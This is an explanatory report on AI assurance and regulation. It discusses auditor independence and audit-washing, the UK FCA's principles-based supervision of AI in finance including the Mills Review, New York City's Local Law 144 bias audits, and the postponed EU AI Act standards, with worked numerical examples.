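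The government also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. Its main product so far is the Centre for AI Measurement, run by NPL, which is meant to make AI testing more scientifically rigorous. The government awarded NPL the contract without a competition. According to Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement website, the contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs from April 2026 to March 2030. If all this money comes from the fund, only about 5% is left for other projects.

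NPL scheduled the centre's official launch for 10 November 2026, so it is too early to expect results. Two firms may measure the same system differently, and customers cannot tell which is right. The centre could eventually help with this problem, which is one of the hardest in the field.

### When the client chooses the auditor

Clients usually choose and pay their own auditors. This is not among the roadmap's four obstacles, but Groves and colleagues give it more attention. They call an assessor "second-party" if it has a contract with the organisation it assesses, and reserve "third-party" for assessors without one. Under this definition, many firms that advertise third-party assurance provide second-party assurance.

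Suppose an auditor makes a profit of £10,000 a year from the bank in the loan example and hopes to keep the bank as a client for five more years. If the auditor reports that the software is unfair, there is a 50% chance that the bank will hire somebody else, so honesty costs the auditor an average of £25,000. If the auditor passes the software and somebody later exposes the mistake, it loses £500,000 of other business. The auditor therefore does better financially by passing the software if the chance of exposure is below 5%, which could easily be the case when only the bank sees the report.

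The bank can ask for a narrow audit, supply a favourable sample or choose an easy criterion. The auditor can then report truthfully that the software passed and, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, does not need to falsify anything.

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for audits whose weak criteria misrepresent a system's characteristics, performance or risks. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, traces this use of the term to the legal scholars Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu. The non-profit Mozilla told the agency that audits are credible only if auditors have the right incentives and enough independence and access.

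A weak audit can be worse than none, because other people rely on it. Suppose 100 banks have their loan software audited, and 30 of the systems have a serious fault. A strict auditor catches 80% of the faults and a weak one catches 10%. Neither raises false alarms.

| | Strict auditor | Weak auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty systems that fail | 24 | 3 |
| Faulty systems that pass | 6 | 27 |
| Sound systems that pass | 70 | 70 |
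| Share of passed systems with a fault | 8% | 28% |

Before any audit, 30% of the systems were faulty. A pass from the weak auditor therefore gives a customer almost no information, but the certificate may look the same as the strict auditor's. Customers may also assume too much about certificates. Groves and colleagues cite a British poll in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must have a certificate before they reach the market.

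NTIA recommended requiring audits for high-risk systems, where regulators had the authority, and having the government support independent evaluators. Commenters disagreed about whether audits should be compulsory and whether independent audits were possible before anyone had agreed on the criteria. A mandate would cover companies that would never volunteer for an audit, but on its own it would also create more business for lenient auditors.

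The British consortium intends its code of ethics to cover independence. The experiment with software developers suggests that a voluntary code may not achieve much by itself. A register could do more if bad work led to removal from it. Two people interviewed by Groves and colleagues wanted regulators to enforce professional norms against certified individuals and firms.

### The market's defence

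Supporters of the industry argue that customers increasingly want honest assessments. techUK says that investors ask for assurance evidence before they invest, insurers consider it when they decide what to cover, and buyers write AI governance into contracts. techUK gives no figures, and RAi UK's participants were still asking what insurers require. But the mechanism is plausible. An insurer that expects to pay for a system's failures doesn't benefit from a flattering report, so an auditor with a reputation for strictness could win work from the insurer's clients.

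One interviewee from a multinational consultancy described asking a smaller company to go through a demanding certification process. Certification then allowed the company to work with many of the consultancy's competitors too, so it was commercially rewarding even though no law required it.

Groves and colleagues also use the history of the seat belt. An engineer at Volvo designed the three-point belt in 1959. The company waived its patent rights, ran crash tests to show that the belt worked, and helped to persuade the rest of the industry to adopt it. Governments later made belts compulsory. This is a good example of a company improving safety before the law required it, but Volvo could demonstrate the belt's benefits in crash tests, and AI assurance does not yet have comparable evidence. One interviewee claimed that audited AI performs better, but this could be because better companies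 are more willing to have audits.

Accountants argue that their profession offers a model for AI assurance. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), welcomed the roadmap's attention to independence, competence and ethics, which ICAEW's own code also covers. Accountants are potential suppliers of AI assurance, so they stand to gain from this comparison. Financial auditors are also usually paid by the companies they audit, but they work under detailed standards and regulators who can punish them, and most AI auditors do not.

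Regulation can also harm the market. One interviewee thought the audit requirements in the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, were so demanding that only very large firms could meet them, so most of the work had gone to the Big 4 accountancy firms. Another wanted compulsory annual audits, because a company that expects a check every year has a reason to comply in advance. If both are right, legislatures should require audits but keep the administrative demands low enough for smaller specialists to compete.

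Buyers are probably the market's best source of discipline. Buckley (2026), summarising a techUK paper in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, points out that most operators of essential services such as energy and water buy AI instead of building it. They can demand evidence before signing a contract, and suppliers can reuse good evidence with several customers, which reduces the cost. A buyer could also choose the auditor, so that the supplier would no longer be the auditor's client.

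This works best when the fault harms the buyer. A water company has good reason to find out whether its leak detector misses leaks. A bank that buys loan software will check carefully whether borrowers repay, but it has less reason to pay for a search for unfair rejections, because much of the harm falls on applicants, who have no say in the contract.

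## How UK financial regulators judge their principles-based approach

A bank may have little reason to look for people its loan software has unfairly rejected, but a regulator can require it to. In Britain this is mainly the job of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers. The Bank of England oversees the stability of the financial system, and its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) checks that banks and insurers are financially sound.

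UK financial regulators rely mostly on existing broad duties to govern AI. *AI regulation in financial services*, published by the law firm BCLP in December 2025, describes how they resisted calls for an AI-specific rulebook. The FCA confirmed in June 2026 that it would not introduce new AI regulations, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement* (2026). Because the FCA inspects firms, surveys consumers and answers to Parliament, UK finance probably offers the fullest record of a regulator applying broad duties to AI, though much of that record is the regulator's assessment of its own work.

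### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, who are mostly individuals and small businesses. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The Duty divides good outcomes into four areas, none of them specific to AI, so a bank has to work out what each one requires of its software.

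The table does this for the bank in the loan example. The difficulties in the last column come from *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026). Sheldon Mills was an executive director of the FCA, whose board had asked him to study how AI might change retail finance.

| Area | What the bank might check | How AI makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services | Whether the loans suit the people the software approves | The model may have learned past patterns of bias |
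| Price and value | Whether higher interest rates reflect higher risk | Harmless personalisation can be hard to tell from overcharging |
| Consumer understanding | Whether applicants understand the terms | Different applicants may see different explanations |
| Consumer support | Whether rejected applicants can get help | Complex or sensitive cases may still need a person |

Firms must also monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others. The bank should therefore notice the gap in approval rates between groups A and B and be able to explain it. But the Duty sets no minimum ratio, so a ratio of 0.75 is not automatically a breach. The FCA might accept the gap if it reflects applicants' ability to repay, but the bank would have a much weaker case if the gap comes from postcodes that add almost nothing to the model's accuracy.

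The Consumer Duty's reporting requirement is closer to a rule than the rest of the Duty. According to the FCA's *Consumer Duty board reports*, a firm must prepare a report for its governing body on the results of its monitoring and any action it needs to take. An inspector can easily check whether the report exists, but judging whether the outcomes in it are good takes much more work.

### The Senior Managers Regime

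The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for parts of a firm. It began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most other financial firms. If a firm breaks a requirement, the regulator can act against the senior manager in charge of that area, but it must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job.

At the bank, the head of risk or the head of operations would probably answer for the loan software. If that person saw the approval ratio every month, asked why it was so low, and had the engineers test a version without postcodes, they would have a good defence even if the FCA later disagreed with their decision. A manager who never asked for the figures would lack that defence. The regime therefore gives managers a selfish reason to want assurance, because test results, a record of alternatives or an assurance case could help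 show that they took reasonable steps.

Regulators have already applied the regime to technology from a supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its supplier properly. A manager who buys an AI model and simply trusts the developer's test results could face a similar penalty.

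Mills sees personal accountability as a check on firms that might otherwise accept fines as a cost of racing to adopt AI. This partly answers Black's worry that firms regulated by principles will calculate what they can get away with, because a manager who could lose their career will weigh the risks differently from the firm. The threat works only if regulators use it and can tell which manager was responsible.

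### The lesson of 2008

Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime after an earlier version of principles-based supervision had failed. Before the financial crisis, the FSA, the FCA's predecessor, supervised banks under broad principles and left many decisions to their managers. Northern Rock, one of those banks, funded its mortgages largely by borrowing from financial markets. When the markets froze in 2007, its customers queued to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalised the bank in 2008. The FSA's internal audit concluded that its supervision of Northern Rock had not been acceptable.

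In 2009 Hector Sants, then the FSA's chief executive, conceded that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, criticised the broader assumption that a firm's managers are better placed than the regulator to judge its risks. Much of the case for principles in AI rests on the same assumption. Firms usually know more about their AI than the FCA does, just as Northern Rock knew more about its borrowing than the FSA did. But they can still misjudge the risks, especially if their profits depend on the judgement they reach.

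Banks also had to follow long international rules on capital, and these let them hold very little capital against mortgage securities that turned out to be dangerous. The crisis therefore did not show that detailed rules would have worked, and Black's conclusion that rules had not done much better than principles seems fair. Sants kept principles but wanted supervisors to be more intrusive and to judge the outcomes of firms' decisions. The FCA's emphasis on outcomes comes from this change.

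Before 2008, supervisors also concentrated on individual firms and paid too little attention to risks that many firms shared. The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime work firm by firm too, which could be a serious weakness if firms buy the same AI.

Suppose each lender's software wrongly rejects 5% of good borrowers. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, a good borrower who applies to three of them has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being rejected by all three. If all three use the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 1 in 20. Each lender's own tests would show a 5% error rate in both cases, so each could have a good record under the Duty while some people could not borrow anywhere.

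### The evidence the FCA collects

The FCA has several ways of finding out how firms and customers fare under its duties.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of firms | Whether firms have controls and use them | Whether the controls leave customers better off |
| Consumer surveys | What people use, want and worry about | Harm that people have not noticed |
| Complaints | Problems that customers notice and report | People who do not know they have a reason to complain |
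| Firms' data on outcomes | Whether particular groups do worse | Anything the firms do not measure |
| AI Live Testing | How particular AI systems behave in real markets | Systems at firms that do not apply |

The FCA often combines these sources. For example, its *Consumer understanding* draws on a September 2025 survey of 38 firms about topics such as testing and governance. Its *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* also draws on survey data, along with research with 1,500 consumers and interviews with experts.

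The FCA found that most firms in its review of outcomes monitoring could not show how they effectively monitored and acted on outcomes for vulnerable customers, according to Insurance Age's *FCA finds ineffective monitoring of outcomes for vulnerable customers*. Some firms lacked a clear idea of what good looked like.

This finding is awkward for the FCA, which lets firms choose their own methods and judges them by outcomes. It needs to know whether those methods worked, and many firms could not tell it. The finding is fairly credible, because the FCA had little reason to exaggerate a problem with one of its main policies.

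Complaints are a poor substitute for data on customer outcomes. Forvis Mazars' *Consumer Duty*, a consultancy's summary of another FCA review, lists over-reliance on complaints among the weaknesses the FCA found. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects 1,000 good borrowers, who see only the rejection and not the error behind it. If 1% complain, the bank receives ten complaints, which might be fewer than it gets when its app stops working for an afternoon. The FCA preferred the approach of a smaller firm that combined its operating data with data on what happened to customers after they used its services.

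AI Live Testing examines the technology more directly. Firms that are ready to use an AI system in real markets apply to work with the FCA and its technical partner, Advai. Many of the early applications concerned retail finance, and MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative* mentions help with debts, financial advice and handling complaints. The FCA planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each but said it might accept more. It promised to publish an evaluation after about 12 months.

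With so few firms, the scheme can reveal problems but cannot show that they are rare. If 20 firms took part and testers found no serious fault in any of their systems, the true share of systems with such a fault could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence, even if the FCA had picked the firms at random. But the firms volunteered, so they are probably more careful than average. An evaluation would be most useful if it reported which faults the testers found, what the firms changed as a result, and whether customers then fared better.

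### The dispute over "wait and see"

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a "wait and see" approach. The committee had opened its inquiry, *AI in financial services* (2025), in February 2025 and written to AI providers that September.

The committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who is accountable when AI causes harm. It also asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the same date, which would let the financial regulators oversee the services those companies supply to the sector.

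It also wanted AI stress tests. In an ordinary stress test, banks estimate how a severe recession would affect their finances. An AI version might estimate the effects of a widely used model failing for three days, or of many trading agents trying to sell the same asset at once. Such a test could reveal the shared risks that firm-by-firm supervision misses.

The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA published their replies in April. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the Bank rejected the description "wait and see". It pointed to the principles it issued in 2023 for managing the risks of banks' models, its monitoring of how firms use AI, and its plans to question firms about AI during supervision. It was also working with foreign authorities on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when the agents might all behave alike and make a crisis worse.

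The FCA emphasised its contact with industry, its testing services and a 2024 document on how existing duties apply to AI. The Treasury was still gathering evidence about critical third parties and expected to make its first designation decisions in 2026.

The Bank was right that it was doing more than waiting. But the regulators mostly listed activities such as monitoring, research and meetings, which a regulator can carry out while firms remain unsure what it wants. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says that firms had welcomed the FCA's decision not to write AI rules but found it hard to apply the existing framework to new uses of AI. The committee's request for guidance therefore addressed a real problem. The Bank's simulations may eventually help with stress tests, but they are research into how agents behave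 and do not test whether particular firms could cope.

### The Mills Review

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published in July, draws on 140 written submissions, focus groups and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. Mills concludes that the regulatory framework "remains fit for purpose", but that it will come under more strain as AI systems act with less human involvement. He describes this change as a spectrum with five human roles.

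| Human role | What the AI does | Consumer Duty | Resilience to shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Works | Works |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the human | Works | Becomes more complex |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the human decides | Works, with questions about fair value | Becomes more complex |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the human to authorise | Becomes more complex | Under pressure |
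| Observer | Acts continuously within limits | Under pressure | Could fail across the whole system |

Mills thinks the Senior Managers Regime works well when the human is an operator, collaborator or consultant, but may work less well when the human only approves or observes. If a bank's software only recommends a decision, a manager can ask staff why they followed the recommendation. If the software approves loans, changes interest rates and updates itself all day, the manager may not understand a particular decision or have had any chance to stop it. Similarly, a customer who consented once may not know what an agent is doing on their behalf a year later.

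The spectrum is useful for predicting where the duties will fail first. Mills's assessment of the current system is less convincing. He calls himself an "almost former regulator" and says he was proud to help build the Consumer Duty, so he was partly judging his own work. He notes that no firm wanted to change the system of accountability, but firms have obvious reasons to prefer familiar duties to new rules, whether or not those duties protect customers.

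He also argues that firms can use established methods to demonstrate good outcomes while humans still make the decisions. Yet most firms in the FCA's review of outcomes monitoring could not demonstrate good outcomes for vulnerable customers. The Duty clearly applies to their AI, but the FCA needs better data before it can say that the Duty is working.

When the review came out, the FCA described its principles-based approach as "critical" to keeping pace with change. This is plausible, since Mills had counted more than 20 new frontier models since he began work in late 2025, and a detailed rulebook would have been hard to update quickly enough. However, the FCA could keep pace with change without making customers any better off.

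The consumer survey found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few realise that they may have no formal route to compensation if the advice is bad. The FCA's duties apply only to firms inside its "perimeter", the set of activities that need its authorisation. A bank that recommends a pension must follow these duties, but the provider of a general chatbot that makes much the same recommendation may not have to.

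Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA's board:

1. Review the perimeter within three to six months, including how people use general-purpose AI for their finances.
2. Strengthen oversight of risks that spread across firms and industries.
3. Monitor the move to autonomous AI, and clarify how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to it.
4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab, which runs its testing services.
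5. Create a trusted framework for AI agents, covering their identity, authority and liability.
6. Use AI agents in the FCA's own supervision, with humans still deciding when to intervene.
7. Develop a free public service that uses AI to help people with their finances.

The fourth recommendation matters most for assurance. *Report issued by the Mills Review*, an analysis by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that the FCA would learn to evaluate models itself instead of relying only on what firms and AI providers tell it. Principles work badly when the regulator cannot judge the evidence, and this change would address that weakness. A&O Shearman doubts that Mills made a business case for the seventh recommendation, given everything else the FCA would have to pay for.

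None of the seven would replace the duties with a detailed AI rulebook. Even the framework for AI agents would be principles-based and built on existing regulation.

### Examples of good and poor practice

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), the guidance it had promised after the committee's report. The guidance gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from the FCA's supervision, contact with industry and AI Lab. According to LawFuel, the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

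The FCA found that firms were adopting AI faster than they were learning to govern it. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) includes a press summary that mentions weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The FCA also warned about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers said the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 firms, and they predicted tougher supervision and enforcement.

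These findings are good evidence that broad duties alone had not produced good governance. They are weaker evidence of harm, because a firm can have unclear lines of responsibility without having hurt anyone. They also do not show that firms would have governed AI better under detailed rules.

Lawyers differed on how much the examples helped. David Rundle (2026), a lawyer at BCLP, complained that they shed little light on what the FCA expects. Latham & Watkins told firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. If lawyers generally give this advice, the examples will influence firms a good deal even if they are vague.

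### Whether the examples are becoming rules

The examples are not formally rules. In its earlier publication on board reports, the FCA called its examples "illustrative only" and said that what a firm should do depends on its business and circumstances.

Firms may still treat such examples as rules. Suppose the FCA praised a lender for checking approval rates by group every month, and the bank in the loan example checks every quarter. Quarterly checks might be adequate, but if something went wrong, the bank's compliance officer would find monthly checks easier to defend because they matched the FCA's example. Monthly checks cost little more, so most banks would probably switch even though nobody had required them to.

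The examples could also matter in enforcement. The FCA has long held that its published material can help to establish whether a firm could have predicted that its conduct fell short. An example of poor practice therefore makes it harder for a firm to claim ignorance, even though an example, unlike a rule, cannot be breached.

Firms may all copy the same practice, which is one of the main disadvantages of rules. They could still lack the main advantage of rules, certainty, because the FCA has not promised that copying the practice will be enough. A safe harbour would give them that certainty. The industry was divided beforehand. The trade body TheCityUK reported in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that some members wanted non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a clearly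 defined problem.

The material is also growing quickly. On 19 November the FCA (2026) launched a collection of real examples of AI adoption. Five days later, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported that firms must communicate transparently with customers. The FCA updated its October examples on 1 December. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counted five bodies, each with its own mandate and legal powers, that had produced material relevant to AI in finance within 18 months. Black described guidance accumulating in the same way around the FSA's principle of treating customers fairly.

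The best test of whether the FCA's examples are still guidance will be how it treats a firm that ignores one but gets equally good results. If supervisors reject the firm's explanation and tell it to adopt the recommended practice, that practice has become a rule without consultation. Researchers could look for such cases in the FCA's enforcement decisions, but investigations usually take more than a year, so there will be few to study for some time.

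### Signs of direction

International bodies are also moving from principles towards more specific practices. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities from the major economies, began consulting on 12 sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. These give banks more guidance than a call for responsible AI, but the Board cannot enforce them, so their effect will depend on national regulators. Mills observed that international financial bodies were not yet trying to set comprehensive standards, and that firms often turned to voluntary ones instead.

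The British government has preferred sector-specific rules to a single AI law. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wanted international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. The government has been more willing to extend existing laws. In its April response, the FCA welcomed a plan to bring AI chatbots within the scope of the Online Safety Act. Financial firms will probably receive more detailed guidance on their existing duties over the next few years.

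### Comparing outcomes with a rules-based alternative

The FCA's reviews, surveys and tests cover only firms under its own approach, so they cannot show whether detailed rules would work better. The Mills Review drew on an analysis of how other countries adopt and regulate AI, but its conclusion that the UK's framework is fit for purpose is a judgement about the framework's design rather than a measurement of how customers fare under different systems.

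Suppose the FCA found that AI tools gave unsuitable advice to 4% of customers. Its principles-based approach could be a success if detailed rules would have led to 6%, or a failure if they would have led to 2%. Comparing the figure with earlier years would not show which is true, because the models keep improving.

The FCA could make a fairer comparison by testing a narrow, common task, such as explaining to applicants why a lender's AI rejected them. It could recruit 60 lenders and randomly assign half to follow a detailed checklist, while the rest relied on the Consumer Duty alone. Trained testers could then submit similar applications to every lender without revealing who they were. The FCA would count how many testers received a correct explanation and understood what they could do next, and record what each approach cost the lenders.

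Some people would object that one group of customers would get less protection, but nobody knows which group that would be. The FCA would not need the experiment if it already had good evidence on the question. The results would apply only to simple, repeated tasks, where theory suggests that rules should do well.

The FCA has run randomised trials with firms before. In one, credit card companies stopped showing some new customers the option of automatically repaying only the minimum each month. More customers set up larger automatic payments, but they did not end up with noticeably less debt, partly because they made fewer manual payments. If the FCA had measured only what customers signed up for, it would have counted the change as a success.

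## Three legal regimes compared

Financial regulators such as the FCA apply general duties to AI. Other authorities have written laws about AI itself, which vary widely in how specific they are. New York City tells employers which ratio to publish, while the European Union sets broad requirements and asks standards committees to supply the detail. California and the EU also have rules for developers of the most capable models, who write much of their own safety frameworks.

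| | New York City: hiring tools | EU: high-risk systems | California and EU: frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates | Manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight, be accurate and secure | Write a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents |
| Checker | An independent auditor whom the employer hires, then a city agency | Usually the provider itself, then national authorities | The developer, then California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office |
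| Maximum fine | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for each later one | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation in California; €15 million or 3% of turnover in the EU |
| Record by December 2026 | Few published audits and weak enforcement | None, because the duties start in December 2027 | Little public information |

### New York City's impact ratio

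Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144* states that an employer must commission an independent audit of the tool every year, post a summary on its website, and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The research institute Data & Society commented on the draft rules in *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, which describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias.

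The audit centres on the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, this is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

The combined comparison can reveal gaps that do not appear in the separate ones. In the invented example below, the tool selects 40% each of men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, so the separate ratios for sex and race are both 1.00.

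| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.60 |
| White women | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.60 |

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. The auditor finds the share of each group that scores above the median and compares those shares as a ratio. This can miss a disparity among the top scorers, which matters when an employer considers only the highest scores. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews the top 100 and 80 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

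Local Law 144 also omits age and disability, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not require auditors to test whether the tool picks people who do the job well, so an employer could publish excellent ratios for a tool that chooses at random. It also sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.30 complies by publishing the figure, though it might be breaking other discrimination laws.

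Even a rule this specific leaves the auditor with a lot to decide. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules do not settle how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. Employers can also exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, if they disclose the exclusion. An employer whose tool did badly in the spring could therefore submit only the autumn's data.

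Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits conducted under the law and built software to automate them. They found problems with the data, the range of demographic groups and the impact ratios themselves. Their company, Eticas.ai, has its own broader audit, which gives them a reason to stress the gaps in the legal minimum, but most of these gaps are easy to confirm from the rules.

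### Few audits and one violation

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found published audits for 18 employers and notices to candidates for 13.

The low number of published audits may not mean poor compliance, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to publish one. Compliance would be only 15% if 30% of them used a tool that the law covers (about 117 employers), but 90% if 5% did (about 20). The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that is exempt.

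The city's rules make this worse because they cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other factors. The rules prescribe the arithmetic, but each employer judges in private whether its tool is covered. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, conclude that the law does not apply, and publish nothing.

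The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, was not good at finding violations either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the agency's work. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases. Not all 17 were proven violations, but the agency had apparently missed nearly all the cases that needed a closer look.

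DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The Comptroller's own summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the agency particularly struggled when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Job applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, so they had no reason to complain.

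Missing information seems to have done the most damage, and weak enforcement added to it. The level of detail was probably not the main problem, because most of the failures happened before any auditor had to calculate anything, as when an employer commissioned no audit. A broad duty to "use hiring tools fairly" would have been just as hard to enforce against employers that nobody knew were using them.

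The potential fines are large, but there was so little enforcement that they probably gave employers little financial reason to commission an audit. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could in theory owe about $546,500. If an audit cost $20,000, commissioning one would save money on average only if the chance of a full penalty was above about 4%. The actual chance was probably lower. Employers also had a reason not to publish a bad ratio, since it could give rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit.

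Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The most useful change to the law itself might be to require every large employer to file a short declaration saying whether it uses automated tools in hiring and, if so, why it does or does not consider them covered. Employers could still lie, but they would have to make a false statement rather than stay silent.

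### How the EU makes broad requirements checkable

The same hiring tool would count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Its provider would have to manage risks throughout the tool's life, train it on sufficiently representative data, keep technical records, allow effective human oversight, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. These requirements cover much more than New York's ratio, including harms to older and disabled applicants, but an inspector cannot measure whether a tool's accuracy is "appropriate".

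The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards that translate the EU's legal requirements into procedures and tests. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities will assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not. This is a form of safe harbour. A provider can ignore the standard, but then has to show by other means that it complies with the law.

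Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the standards should make it easier to turn legal requirements into concrete processes and workflows. For the hiring tool, the law requires appropriate accuracy, a standard might specify how to choose and report a measure of it, and the provider would record the share of tests in which its tool ranked qualified candidates correctly. The standard would probably not set a minimum share, because a reasonable figure for warehouse staff might be useless for surgeons.

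The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, which it does itself for most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools. It checks its quality management system and technical records against the requirements, signs a declaration, applies the CE mark that shows a product meets EU law, and registers the system in a database. An outside organisation, called a notified body, must take part in assessing some biometric systems and many products that already need one, such as medical devices.

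The EU's law is much broader than New York City's, yet it lets most providers assess their own systems, while New York requires an independent auditor. European authorities can demand the records later and impose far larger fines, but they will have to choose which of many thousands of systems to inspect. Because of the database, they should at least avoid the DCWP's problem of not knowing who supplies the tools.

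Leaving the detail to standards committees also raises objections. Much of the expertise on AI belongs to the companies that sell it, which can afford to send employees to meetings for years. A choice about how much discrimination is acceptable may then look like a technical choice about metrics. Civil society groups can take part, but they usually have less money and fewer specialists. However, officials working alone might write standards that nobody could follow.

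### Standards that arrived late

The Commission had wanted the standards by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only that October. The high-risk requirements, which include accurate systems and representative data, were due to apply in August 2026, and companies still lacked the promised explanation of how to meet them.

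In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the requirements through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the Commission first suggested that the requirements should start whenever the standards and guidelines were ready, with fixed dates only as a backstop. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, the amendments appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later.

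| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on particular uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Full enforcement powers over those providers for the AI Office |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products |

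If the law takes effect only when the standards are ready, its opponents can delay it by prolonging committee meetings. A fixed date avoids this, but the standards may not be ready by then. The Commission can reduce that risk by writing its own "common specifications" as a substitute.

The requirements for stand-alone systems will therefore apply 16 months later than planned. Until then, applicants in Europe have to rely on existing discrimination and data protection law. Companies avoid spending money on compliance work that a later standard might make useless.

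The level of detail was a cause of the failure in this case. The broad requirements had been in the statute since 2024, and the EU could have told companies to start meeting them and justify their methods, as Britain does in finance, but it decided that the requirements were not usable on their own. Kaplow's model measures the cost of writing rules in money, but the EU also lost time. However, Lewis Silkin notes that the amendments were also meant to simplify the Act and reduce the regulatory burden, so the missing standards may have been partly a convenient reason for a delay that many companies wanted anyway.

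According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could let more companies hold the group data that assessors need for a bias test, but it will help only if companies collect the data and applicants are willing to provide it.

No compliance record for these requirements will exist until 2028 at the earliest. Even then, the first evidence is likely to be providers' declarations about their own systems.

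### Rules that companies write for themselves

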